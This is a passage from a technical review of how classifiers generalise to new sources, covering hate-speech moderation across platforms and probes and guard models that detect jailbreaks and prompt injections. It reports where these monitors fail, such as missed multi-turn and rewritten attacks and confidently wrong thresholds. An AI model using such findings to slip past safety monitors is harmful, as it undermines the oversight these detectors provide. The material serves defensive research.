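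The CATCH and HATE-WATCH papers check for invariance by plotting representations of posts from different platforms and looking for overlap. Their methods produce more overlap than HateBERT. However, as with distribution matching, features can have the same distribution on two platforms but relate differently to the label.

### Language models

A language model pretrained on text from many platforms might not need this kind of training. Sheth and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few labelled examples from each test platform and compared it with CATCH, which had trained on many posts from another platform but none from the test platform. GPT-4 did better on Gab (0.64 against 0.61) and Twitter (0.67 against 0.64), and CATCH did better on Reddit (0.71 against 0.66) and YouTube (0.70 against 0.63). GPT-4 was released in 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

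Combining sources is another option. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) fine-tunes a language model on instructions made from many hate-speech datasets and tests it on familiar and unfamiliar sources. The model was competitive with the best classifiers built for individual tasks, and often better. According to the paper, prompting large language models alone has not consistently outperformed earlier methods by a significant margin.

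*PersonaHate* (2026) trains classifiers entirely on synthetic posts written by a language model from the viewpoints of different personas. The best classifiers had F1 scores above 70% on three of four benchmarks of human-written posts. Synthetic data could in principle include more varied situations than three real websites. But one language model writes all the posts, so the personas aren't independent observations of how platforms differ.

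### When platforms give the same comment different labels

The methods described so far assume that a single classifier could work on every platform. That assumption fails if platforms have different rules. *Case as Judge* (2026) and *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) both start from the observation that whether content breaks the rules depends on the policy and the community. Annotators differ too. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a study of transfer between 14 languages, notes that people's perception of hate varies across settings.

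In the earlier example, the parents' forum removes mild sarcasm and the newspaper's site doesn't. Suppose both remove threats and receive the same mix of threats, sarcasm and harmless comments. Any representation has to put the sarcastic comments in some group, alone or with other comments. That group has a higher removal rate on the forum, so the best prediction for it differs between the sites.

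Every representation therefore violates IRM's condition. Even one that records only whether a comment contains a threat violates it, because the forum removes some comments without threats and the newspaper removes none. IRMv1 would still return a classifier, but it would not be invariant.

The disagreement also limits every other method that sees only the comment. Let $y^A(X)$ and $y^B(X)$ be the correct labels of a comment on two sites with the same mix of comments. Any classifier $f$ is wrong on at least one site whenever these labels differ, so its error rates satisfy

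$$R^A(f)+R^B(f)\ \ge\ \Pr\left[y^A(X)\neq y^B(X)\right].$$

If 20% of comments are sarcastic, the error rates on the two sites add up to at least 20%, so at least one site has an error rate of 10% or more. Training on more websites can't lower these minimums.

Research datasets contain disagreements of this kind. One widely used collection of tweets has three labels: hate speech, offensive but not hateful, and neither. The 2018 study *All You Need is "Love"* merged the offensive tweets with the harmless ones, and offensive tweets made up roughly 80% of the merged class. The HATE-WATCH paper describes counting them as hateful, which gives them the opposite label. (The paper reports that 36.7% of posts are hateful, which is too low for the rule it describes, so its actual labels may have been different.) A classifier trained on one version could score very badly on the other even if its representation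 of the text transferred perfectly.

According to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, the content labelled "hate speech" in one Twitter dataset is very different from that in another, but close to the content labelled "identity hate" in a third. A drop in accuracy between datasets therefore doesn't show by itself that a classifier relied on environmental features, because the label definitions may also differ. To separate the two causes, researchers could ask moderators from both platforms to label the same comments.

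HATE-WATCH doesn't solve this problem. Sheth and colleagues recognise that platforms have different policies, but they use the target of hate as a stand-in for policy because policies are hard to quantify. Removing information about the target gives the classifier no information about whether the parents' forum allows sarcasm.

### A shared core of harm

Platforms may disagree mainly about borderline cases and agree about the worst content. If so, the newspaper and the forum would label threats, for example, the same way. An invariant classifier could then exist for the narrower task of finding threats, and each site could handle sarcasm separately.

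The evidence is consistent with such a core. The classifier trained on Wikipedia caught nearly all explicitly abusive tweets, and PEACE had a lower error rate on calls for violence than on other offensive posts. In the *PersonaHate* tests, the same synthetic training data gave reasonable results on three of the four benchmarks, even though the benchmarks use different labelling schemes. Some separate hate from offensive language, and one rates severity.

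These results don't measure how large the core is. Explicit abuse is also easier to recognise, so a classifier's success on it doesn't prove that platforms agree on how to label it. A classifier with an F1 score of 70% could still make many errors on the cases where rules differ.

### Supplying the policy as input

The other reply is to give the classifier the platform's rules. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task as estimating

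$$P(\text{violation}\mid \text{content } C,\ \text{policy } P).$$

If a classifier receives each site's policy along with the comment, it can correctly give the same sarcastic comment different labels on two sites. The comment and policy together may predict the label in the same way across sites, even though the comment alone does not.

This approach also avoids retraining. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) explains that a platform can respond to a rule change by editing the prompt, but warns that a model may interpret policies too rigidly. *Case as Judge* argues that a comment's meaning is relatively stable while policies change, so it keeps the two separate and compares new comments with past cases. It reports results that support this design, but notes that language models' decisions can depend on the input's wording, formatting and length.

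Other tests show that models often fail to apply the policy they receive. *GMP* (2026) gave more than 20 language models moderation rules that could change. The models struggled when the rules contradicted the judgements they had learned in training. The benchmark covers only English text and may not include the most unusual rules of small communities, so the problem could be worse in the cases it leaves out.

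*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Giving the models Bluesky's full policy didn't close the gap in their performance, and the paper concludes that they were hard to steer with written instructions.

The same study shows that a platform's past decisions do not always match its policy. Human annotators examined posts similar in meaning to ones Bluesky had moderated and judged nearly 35% of them to be unsafe posts that the platform had missed. A classifier trained on Bluesky's decisions would learn to treat such posts as acceptable, and a test scored against the same decisions would penalise a classifier that flagged them.

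Putting the policy in the prompt also doesn't remove the problem of having few environments. If a model has learned to moderate under three sets of rules that all allow sarcasm, its training data contain no example of how a ban on sarcasm should change its verdicts, so it has to rely on what it learned about language and rules in pretraining. Engineers can test whether it responds to the ban before they have any comments from the parents' forum, by running the model on the same sarcastic comments with and without the ban and counting how many verdicts change.

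## Do detectors of malicious prompts work on sources they were not trained on?

A website that adds an AI assistant has to catch *malicious prompts* as well as abusive comments. Malicious prompts include requests for dangerous help, *jailbreaks* (prompts worded to get around a model's safety training) and *prompt injections* (instructions that an outsider plants in an email or web page to divert an assistant that reads it). Researchers mostly train and test detectors on public collections of such prompts, so the website's own users and documents are a new environment for the detectors.

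Two kinds of detector are common. A *guard model* is a language model that engineers have trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It runs separately from the assistant, which adds cost. An *activation probe* is a much smaller classifier that reads the assistant's *activations*, the numbers its language model computes while it processes a prompt. If $h$ is the vector of activations, a linear probe estimates the probability that the prompt is malicious as

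$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}.$$

Training fits only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and leaves the language model unchanged. A language model pretrained on text from very many sources may already represent malicious intent similarly across them. If so, the probe can use an invariant feature.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security vendor Zenity, tested how well probes transfer between 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged one small dataset with another that had the same purpose and system prompt, leaving 17 environments. The main probe reads 4,096 activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message.

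Fomin compared cross-validation within the datasets with a leave-one-environment-out test, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
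| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

The two scores in the last row differ by 16.9 points, so one of the printed figures must be slightly off. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe ranked about one in 250 pairs of prompts in the wrong order under cross-validation, and about one in 11 on a dataset left out of training. Average accuracy on left-out datasets was 81.8% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and at most 83.0% with a 70-billion-parameter one, so using a much larger model didn't solve the problem.

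Part of the drop in AUC may come from the way Fomin calculated it, which was to pool scores from 17 probes. The pooled AUC compares malicious prompts scored by one probe with benign prompts scored by another. If one probe's scores run higher than another's, the pooled AUC falls even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. On the six datasets that contain both classes, where a single probe can rank all the prompts, the AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the ranking itself was poor on some datasets.

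Six datasets also have official test sets, which show how accuracy on new prompts from a source used in training compares with accuracy on a source left out of it.

| Dataset | Contents | Familiar source | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Injections and benign prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and benign prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
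| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Injections and benign prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Injections and benign prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The gaps run from 1.2 to 25.4 points. They are approximate, because the two columns use different samples from each dataset.

The type of attack doesn't predict the result well. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, but when each was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections against assistants that use tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. The Llama probe reached 90% accuracy on seven of the 17 datasets, but on only three of the 12 that contain attacks.

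### Features that identify the dataset

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a probe can do well in cross-validation by identifying which dataset a prompt came from. For example, if every Enron email in the training data is benign, a probe can classify a new one as benign from its layout alone. The datasets are easy to tell apart, since a linear classifier using the same Llama activations identified the correct one 89.1% of the time.

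Single-class datasets can't explain the whole gap, though, because it averaged 12.5 points in the five datasets with a more even mix of classes.

To find the features responsible, Fomin used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses the activations as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at once. Each feature is meant to correspond to one recognisable concept. Fomin then trained a probe on these features with all the datasets, and again with each dataset left out. The *retention* of feature $j$ is

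$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is its weight in the full probe and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$. Suppose a feature that responds to email headers has a weight of −2.0 in the full probe and −0.1 without the Enron emails. Its retention is at most 0.05, so nearly all its influence came from one source. A negative retention means that the weight changed sign.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. The count depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, 14% of the features would be shortcuts at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were much more active on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so a simpler check of how well each feature separates the classes would have missed them.

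Retention is a limited diagnostic. It is measured by leaving out one dataset at a time, so if two datasets share the same formatting, a feature that detects the formatting can keep its weight when either is missing. And when Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts, the average AUC on the mixed datasets only went from 0.867 to 0.866, evidently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

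### Remedies that changed little

Fomin tried seven remedies, six on Llama and the last in the table on Gemma. The reported changes appear to be in average accuracy on left-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial matching of features across datasets | +0.4 |
| Removing the directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting datasets by the inverse of their size | −1.0 |
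| Weighting by the inverse square root of their size | −0.5 |
| Giving attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Removing 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The average changes were small, but accuracy changed a lot on individual datasets. Adversarial matching raised accuracy by 13 points on one dataset and lowered it by 9 on another, and its results varied considerably between training runs. Removing the identifying directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on a set of email injections and lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

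A linear classifier needs at most 16 directions to tell 17 datasets apart, and Fomin removed all 16. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average. The malicious-or-benign probe also had 9.2% of its weight norm in the 16 directions that identify the dataset, compared with 0.4% for random ones. Fomin concludes that the signals for source and malice partly overlap, and that a remedy would have to separate them.

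Because the benchmark includes eleven single-class datasets, many differences between datasets are also differences between malicious and benign prompts, so removing them removes useful evidence. Single-class datasets are also an extreme case of label shift, which adversarial matching handles badly. ISR-Mean avoids both problems by comparing averages within one class. None of the seven remedies made comparisons within a class, so their failure is weak evidence about methods that do.

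Fomin didn't test IRM, but single-class datasets would weaken it too. In an all-malicious dataset, a feature that identifies the source predicts the label as perfectly as a true sign of malice does, so both satisfy IRM's condition. Only six of the 17 datasets contain both classes, so IRM would have only six environments that help distinguish the two kinds of feature. Reweighting is also limited, because it changes how much each source counts but adds no information about how sources differ.

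### What the probes respond to

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; published at a conference in July 2026) reports an even larger drop in accuracy. Probes had over 98% accuracy on new prompts from their training distribution for every model and dataset tested. On other distributions, accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, in some cases to almost zero. The scores near zero probably come from test sets with only one class, since a probe that always gave the same answer would score 50% on a balanced set.

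To find the cause, the paper compared the probes with simple classifiers that count short sequences of words. These did about as well, which suggests that the probes needed little information about a prompt's meaning. Experiments on datasets with the harmful meaning removed suggested that the probes relied on surface patterns, namely trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions. Both patterns are environmental features if harmless users on a new platform also use them.

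*The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* found a similar problem in tests of AI agents. For text injections, a baseline using only four metadata values got close to the maximum score, because the attack and clean versions differed in ways unrelated to their meaning. For image injections, a meaningless scrambled banner could be as easy to distinguish from a clean page as a malicious one, and the probe couldn't reliably tell the two banners apart. The paper concludes that a high AUC on such a test isn't evidence that the probe detects the attack's content, though it doesn't rule this out.

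### Misuse probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of shift, in prompt length. Google DeepMind trained probes to detect when users ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. It trained most of these probes on short prompts, but users can send prompts of up to about a million *tokens* (words or parts of words).

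A standard linear probe scores each token and averages the scores, which works badly on long prompts. Suppose a harmful request contains 50 tokens that score +4 each, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. The average is +1.5 in a 100-token prompt, so the probe flags it, but almost exactly −1 in a 900,000-token prompt, so the probe misses it.

One solution is to look for the most suspicious short passage. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected learns a score $v_j$ and a weight $\alpha_j$ for each token, takes the weighted average over every window of ten tokens, and returns the highest:

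$$\max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}.$$

In the table, an *attention probe* uses learned weights of this kind but averages over the whole prompt. *MultiMax* takes the highest token score for each of several learned scoring rules. The last row is a language model instructed to classify the prompt.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Benign long prompts flagged |
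|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax, 20 scoring rules | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The window design handled long attacks nearly as well as training on long prompts did, without the 22-fold increase in training cost. It works because the researchers knew in advance that prompt length would change between environments, and they built a probe whose score depends much less on length. Fomin's datasets differ in ways that are harder to list. Using the highest score can also cause false positives, since a longer prompt gives harmless tokens more chances to score high. The MultiMax probe in the table missed no long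 attacks but flagged 82% of benign long prompts.

The selected probe still missed 26% of conversations in which the harmful purpose appears only over several turns, although its training data included synthetic attacks of this kind. It also missed 42% of the attacks that a language model had rewritten to avoid detection. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable design and varied training data, and that adaptive attackers remain an unsolved problem.

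Retraining a design from different random starting points helped much less than changing the design. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. This reduced a weighted test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points compared with a typical version. Moving from the linear probe to the best design reduced it from 6.4% to 2.5%. Some of the rejected versions did much better on the test data than the ones they kept, which is the same difficulty as in DomainBed.

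They also combined the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classifies only the prompts the probe is uncertain about. With about 8% of prompts passed on, the combination had a lower error than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. A language model probably classifies unfamiliar prompts more accurately than the probe, so passing them on makes sense if the probe is uncertain about them, but the combination can't correct the probe's confident errors.

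### Asking the model to classify the prompt

A probe can also transfer better without any new training sources. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026), both of Zenity, added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the language model to classify the message as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction, and the system then discards the instruction, so the answer the user receives doesn't change.

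They left out each of 13 datasets in turn, nine of which contain attacks. The table gives averages over those nine, calculated from the published scores. The last two columns show the share of attacks the probe catches when it flags 1% of benign prompts, which is closer to how a company would use the probe.

| Language model | AUC, no instruction | AUC, with instruction | Attacks caught, no instruction | Attacks caught, with instruction |
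|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 | 0.936 | 31% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.947 | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 | 0.949 | 18% | 42% |

An instruction to sort prompts into classes called "A" and "B" raised AUC about as much as one that named the real classes, so asking for a classification seems to matter more than saying what the classes are. At the strict threshold, however, the real names did better than "A" and "B", by about 28 points on Llama.

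The instruction may help on Gemma because it makes the difference between malicious and benign activations more similar across sources. David and Fomin calculated the direction from the average benign prompt to the average malicious one, separately for each source of attacks. Without an added instruction, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.18 (0 means unrelated and 1 identical). With a classification instruction, it was 0.90, and a direction calculated from the other sources separated a left-out source's attacks from benign prompts with an AUC of 0.93 instead of 0.74. But almost any added text, even an irrelevant fact, produced most of this improvement. On Llama and Qwen, the directions already transferred well without an instruction.

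Even with the instruction, the Gemma probe caught only 3.8% of the password-extraction attempts in Mosscap at the strict threshold. All the prompts were single chat messages, so the improvement may not carry over to long documents, conversations or records of tool use.

### Guard models and frozen thresholds

The same question applies to guard models, but their training data are often harder to trace. Fomin compared two guard models with the Llama probe, which was never trained on the dataset it was tested on. For each comparison, Fomin adjusted the probe's threshold so that the probe flagged the same share of benign prompts as the guard model.

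| Attacks caught | LlamaGuard | Probe | PromptGuard 2 | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts flagged | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests | 97.4% | 63.9% | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 20.4% |
| Injections in documents | 27.4% | 60.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |

LlamaGuard was far better on the harmful requests it was built for and worse on everything else. PromptGuard 2 beat the probe on two of the three categories, including injections in documents, although Fomin claims in the introduction that the probe does better there. Some of these failures come from a difference in definitions. ProtectAI's detector, which Fomin also tested, caught none of the harmful requests, but it is designed to find injections, so "safe" may be the correct label by its definition for a harmful request that contains no injection.

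A detector's threshold can also fail to transfer to new datasets even when its ranking of prompts does transfer. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) took ProtectAI's detector and two sizes of PromptGuard 2, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts in one dataset, and kept that threshold for all the other datasets. A fourth detector was Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model instructed to look for injections.

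| Attacks missed | ProtectAI | PromptGuard 2, larger | PromptGuard 2, smaller | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset used for the threshold | 55% | 53% | 84% | 31% |
| Injected documents, harmful content | 65% | 22% | 90% | 47% |
| Injected documents, no harmful content | 69% | 69% | 97% | 81% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% | 8% |

The Qwen model ranked the injections without harmful content well, with an AUC of 0.909, but missed 81% of them because its scores on that dataset were lower overall. ProtectAI's detector did worse, with an AUC of 0.42 on the same injections, and it flagged 40% of the benign documents instead of the intended 1%. These results come from only 60 injections with harmful content and 150 without. The best threshold for Fomin's probe also varied between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73.

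Biswas's main claim is that when the detectors miss an attack, they are almost certain it is safe. Their average confidence that a missed attack was safe stayed between 99% and 100% for every detector and dataset with enough misses to measure. For the three guard models, most of this follows from their thresholds, which were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. A guard model misses an attack only if it scores the attack below its threshold, so the three models' confidence on a miss couldn't have been lower than 97.2%, 99.6% and 97.9%. The constant figure across datasets is therefore not separate evidence of how these models behave under shift. The informative result is that so many real attacks scored below 0.03.

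Biswas also shows that a standard measure of calibration can hide this. *Expected calibration error* sorts $N$ prompts into groups by score and calculates

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\text{average score}_b-\text{share of attacks}_b\right|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of prompts in group $b$. For the larger PromptGuard 2, on injections with harmful content, the error was 0.062 over all prompts but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Only 7% of the prompts were attacks, so even very low scores on all of them could add little to the overall figure. In ordinary traffic, where attacks are rarer still, it would be smaller.

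The error on attacks alone isn't really a measure of calibration, though. A detector that gave every prompt in that test a 7% chance of being an attack would be perfectly calibrated on it but useless, and its error on the attacks alone would be 0.93. A company needs to know how many attacks a detector misses, which can't be inferred from good average calibration. It also needs to know whether the detector's confidence is right on the new platform, which can't be inferred from calibration on an old source.

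### Few attacks or few sources

A new kind of misuse may come with only a handful of known examples. This shortage of examples is easier to make up for than a shortage of environments. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied the shortage of examples using spam and dishonest answers from a language model, rather than malicious prompts.

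The spam probes were trained on between one and 150 spam emails from the Enron collection, with either an equal number of ordinary emails or 1,750 of them. The extra ordinary emails raised AUC by 0.045 on average for the five best probes when there were one to ten spam emails, but made no difference when there were 50 to 150. The dishonesty task gave similar results. Adding about as many synthetic spam emails, written by a language model, as there were real ones helped roughly as much as doubling the real ones. Larger amounts reduced performance, probably because the probes learned the language model's style.

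Tyagi and Heimersheim then tested the same probes on a new source, spam text messages, and found no clear benefit from the extra ordinary emails. With one to ten training examples, the extra emails raised AUC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false alarm rate by 3.1 percentage points. With 50 to 150 examples, they lowered both measures slightly.

Fomin's benchmark, by contrast, has many prompts from few sources. Fomin trained each probe on roughly 90,000 to 105,000 prompts from 16 datasets. Under Rosenfeld and colleagues' rule, 16 environments can rule out at most 15 independently varying environmental features, and the activations have 4,096 dimensions. The datasets may vary in far fewer than 4,096 directions, but the failures on left-out datasets suggest that 16 datasets were not enough.

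### From a public dataset to a new platform

David and Fomin describe testing on a dataset left out of training as the condition a deployed detector faces. Such a test is closer to deployment than cross-validation is, but a public dataset still differs in several ways from the prompts a detector would see on a platform.

Dataset builders often borrow from one another. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact duplicates in other datasets, all of them benign, and notes that the test is too easy when datasets built with similar methods remain in training. Leaving out related datasets together makes it harder. The Llama probe caught 71.1% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when each was left out separately, but only 44.6% when both were left out together. The second case is more like a platform that attracts a new category of misuse. However, the test could be too pessimistic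 if some datasets are stranger than anything a platform will receive.

Performance on benign prompts matters just as much, because most traffic is benign. Four of the five benign datasets contain general questions and instructions. When each of these was left out of training, the probe wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 7.6% of its prompts. The fifth contains the Enron emails, and the probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of them. The 17.4% figure is the relevant one for an assistant that reads business email, and an average over all five datasets would hide it.

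Platforms may also disagree about what counts as malicious, as they do about sarcasm in comments. According to a forum post presenting *When Benchmarks Lie*, the detector is meant to raise alerts or block conversations based on each customer's own definition of severity. In the public datasets, each dataset's creators decided what was malicious, so leaving one dataset out of training changes the definition as well as the prompts.

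The Gemini study tested conditions closer to those of a real platform. Kramár and colleagues trained on benign traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another, together with some other benign prompts. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of the benign short prompts in the test. This rate is low, but attacks may be even rarer. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack and the probe caught 91% of them, a million prompts would produce about 91 correct flags and 7,000 false ones. The flags would then need a second check by a language model to be usable.

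The test covers one new product from the same company. Even if Google had chosen that product at random, one success would rule out only a failure rate above 95% across products. The attacks came from experts' collections and language models, not from either product's traffic. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini, but on real traffic these tests measure only false alarms, not how many attacks the probes catch.

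## What helps when only a few environments are available?

A company with data from three websites can partly make up for the missing environments with other information. It may know which feature is unreliable or which changes to a comment leave its label the same, or it may be able to collect some data from the new website. The least demanding approach needs no extra information and looks for hidden environments in the data the company already has.

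### Inferring environments from one pool

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a method called EIIL. It starts with a reference classifier $\tilde\Phi$, usually the result of ordinary training, and divides the training examples into two environments so that this classifier looks as unstable as possible. For each example $i$, it learns a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$ by maximising

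$$\left\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\cdot\tilde\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)\right\|.$$

IRMv1 penalises this gradient, but here the classifier stays fixed and the environments change. IRM or group DRO then trains a new classifier on the inferred environments.

Suppose the reference classifier relies entirely on the word "trash". The best split puts the comments it classifies correctly in one environment and those it misclassifies in the other. The word's reliability then differs much more between the environments than it would between any two real websites. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, EIIL created one environment of mostly birds on their usual backgrounds and another of mostly birds on the opposite background. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 18% higher than that of ordinary training.

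The method depends on the reference classifier having learned the wrong feature. If it relied on threats instead, the same procedure would make threats look unreliable, and the new classifier would learn to ignore them.

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove that every method of this kind needs some such assumption. Their example has the same pooled data as the first two-bit problem, in which the first bit agrees with the label 75% of the time and the second 85%. The first bit could be stable, with the second agreeing 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Or the second bit could be stable, with the first agreeing 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Both cases produce the same pool, so an algorithm given only the pool can't determine which bit to keep. Lin and colleagues also prove that, for any such pool, a different process with different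 invariant features could have produced the same data.

They also tested EIIL on Colored MNIST and on a reversed version, in which colour is stable and the digit's shape is not.

| Test accuracy | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the stable feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |

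EIIL, which is not given environment labels, did as well as IRM on the first dataset but discarded the right feature on the second. IRM did well on both because the labels gave it the information that EIIL lacked.

Lin and colleagues propose using information that is easier to obtain instead, such as when or where each example was recorded. Their method learns to assign examples to environments from this information alone, choosing the assignment under which separate classifiers would improve most on a shared one. They prove necessary and sufficient conditions for the method to find the invariant features. For comments, the information could be the date or the topic of the thread. But dividing the existing comments differently doesn't add new ones, so if none of the three websites has comments about nappies, no division of their archives will show how parents use "trash".

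### Balancing groups when the unreliable feature has a name

Engineers who already know that the word "trash" is unreliable can correct for it with data from a single environment. They can sort the comments into four groups, by whether a comment contains the word and whether it is abusive, and give each group equal total weight. The word then no longer predicts the label in the training data, so ordinary training no longer favours classifiers that use it.

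In the two-bit problem, reweighting can replace IRM completely. The second bit agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled data. Multiplying the weight of the examples where it agrees by 0.59, and of those where it disagrees by 3.33, lowers the agreement to 50%. Ordinary training on the weighted data then gives exactly the IRM predictor, which predicts 0.5 when the first bit is $+1$. This would also work with a single environment. The weighting reduces precision, so 10,000 weighted examples give about the same precision as 5,100 equally weighted ones.

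Group DRO also benefits from better groups. When the groups are the two training environments, it relies on the second bit and has a test loss of 0.834. If the groups instead separate examples where the second bit agrees with the label from those where it disagrees, any reliance on that bit raises the loss in one group. Group DRO then also learns the IRM predictor, with a test loss of 0.375.

The improvement can be large on real comments too. In Qiao and Low's tests, giving group DRO the four groups instead of two environments raised its worst-group accuracy by almost 19 points.

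Balancing works only for the features that engineers name. A classifier that can't use "trash" may rely on "sheep" or other words that often appear with "trash". Naming every feature isn't practical, because just ten unreliable words produce 2,048 combinations of words and label, which leaves fewer than five comments per group, on average, in a collection of 10,000. Some features, such as a sarcastic tone, are hard to detect automatically, so people would have to annotate them. Reweighting the known sources and attack categories didn't help on Fomin's prompt datasets, where nobody knew which features were responsible.

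### Showing the same case in several forms

Engineers who can't name the unreliable features may still know which changes to an input shouldn't affect its label. For example, a request to leak customer data is harmful whether a user types it into a chat window or one AI agent passes it to another. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge to create artificial training environments.

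Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from four publicly available safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them. Each case can appear as a user's prompt, an assistant's response, a conversation, a record of an AI agent using tools, or a record of several agents working together. The resulting 8,482 examples are mostly agent records. The researchers used them to fine-tune an existing model, Qwen3Guard, into UniGuard, a guard model with 600 million parameters.

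Training combines three losses. The classification loss is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The contrastive loss compares the model's internal summaries of the examples in a batch. If $z_i$ is the summary of example $i$ and $P(i)$ is the set of other versions of the same case with the same label, the loss for that example is

$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_p/0.07)}{\sum_{a}\exp(z_i^\top z_a/0.07)},$$

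where $a$ runs over the examples used for comparison. It is low when versions of the same case have similar summaries and other cases have different ones. Unlike IRM, which compares averages between environments, this loss compares individual pairs, so the model can learn directly which differences don't matter.

The calibration loss compares the model's confidence on one version, $c$, with the average probability $r$ that it gives the correct label on the other versions:

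$$0.2\,\max(0,\,c-r-0.05)^2+0.1\,\max(0,\,r-c-0.05)^2.$$

If the model is 95% confident about a prompt but assigns the correct label a probability of only 60% on the agent version, the penalty is 0.018. If the two percentages are swapped, the penalty is 0.009. Pham and colleagues penalise overconfidence more because a person or a stronger model can review the uncertain cases.

UniGuard was tested on three benchmarks with unfamiliar interfaces. ATBench contains agent records in a new format. PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench supply a written policy with each case, which the training data did not. UniGuard's average F1 was 45.12 points higher than the original Qwen3Guard's, and its average calibration error was 35.41 points lower. On eight standard tests with prompts and responses, its average F1 was only 0.35 points lower.

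The versions trained without some of the losses show where the gain comes from. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

| Version | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard | 23.6 | 43.4 |
| New data, classification loss only | 55.7 | 32.8 |
| Classification and contrastive losses | 69.2 | 30.0 |
| Classification and calibration losses | 48.2 | 8.4 |
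| All three losses | 68.7 | 7.9 |

About 32 of the 45 points come from ordinary training on the new data with a new classification layer. The contrastive loss adds about 13 more. Pham and colleagues report that removing it from the full method lowers the score by 20.5 points, but this overstates its importance, because the calibration loss lowers F1 when used without the contrastive loss. Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the calibration loss.

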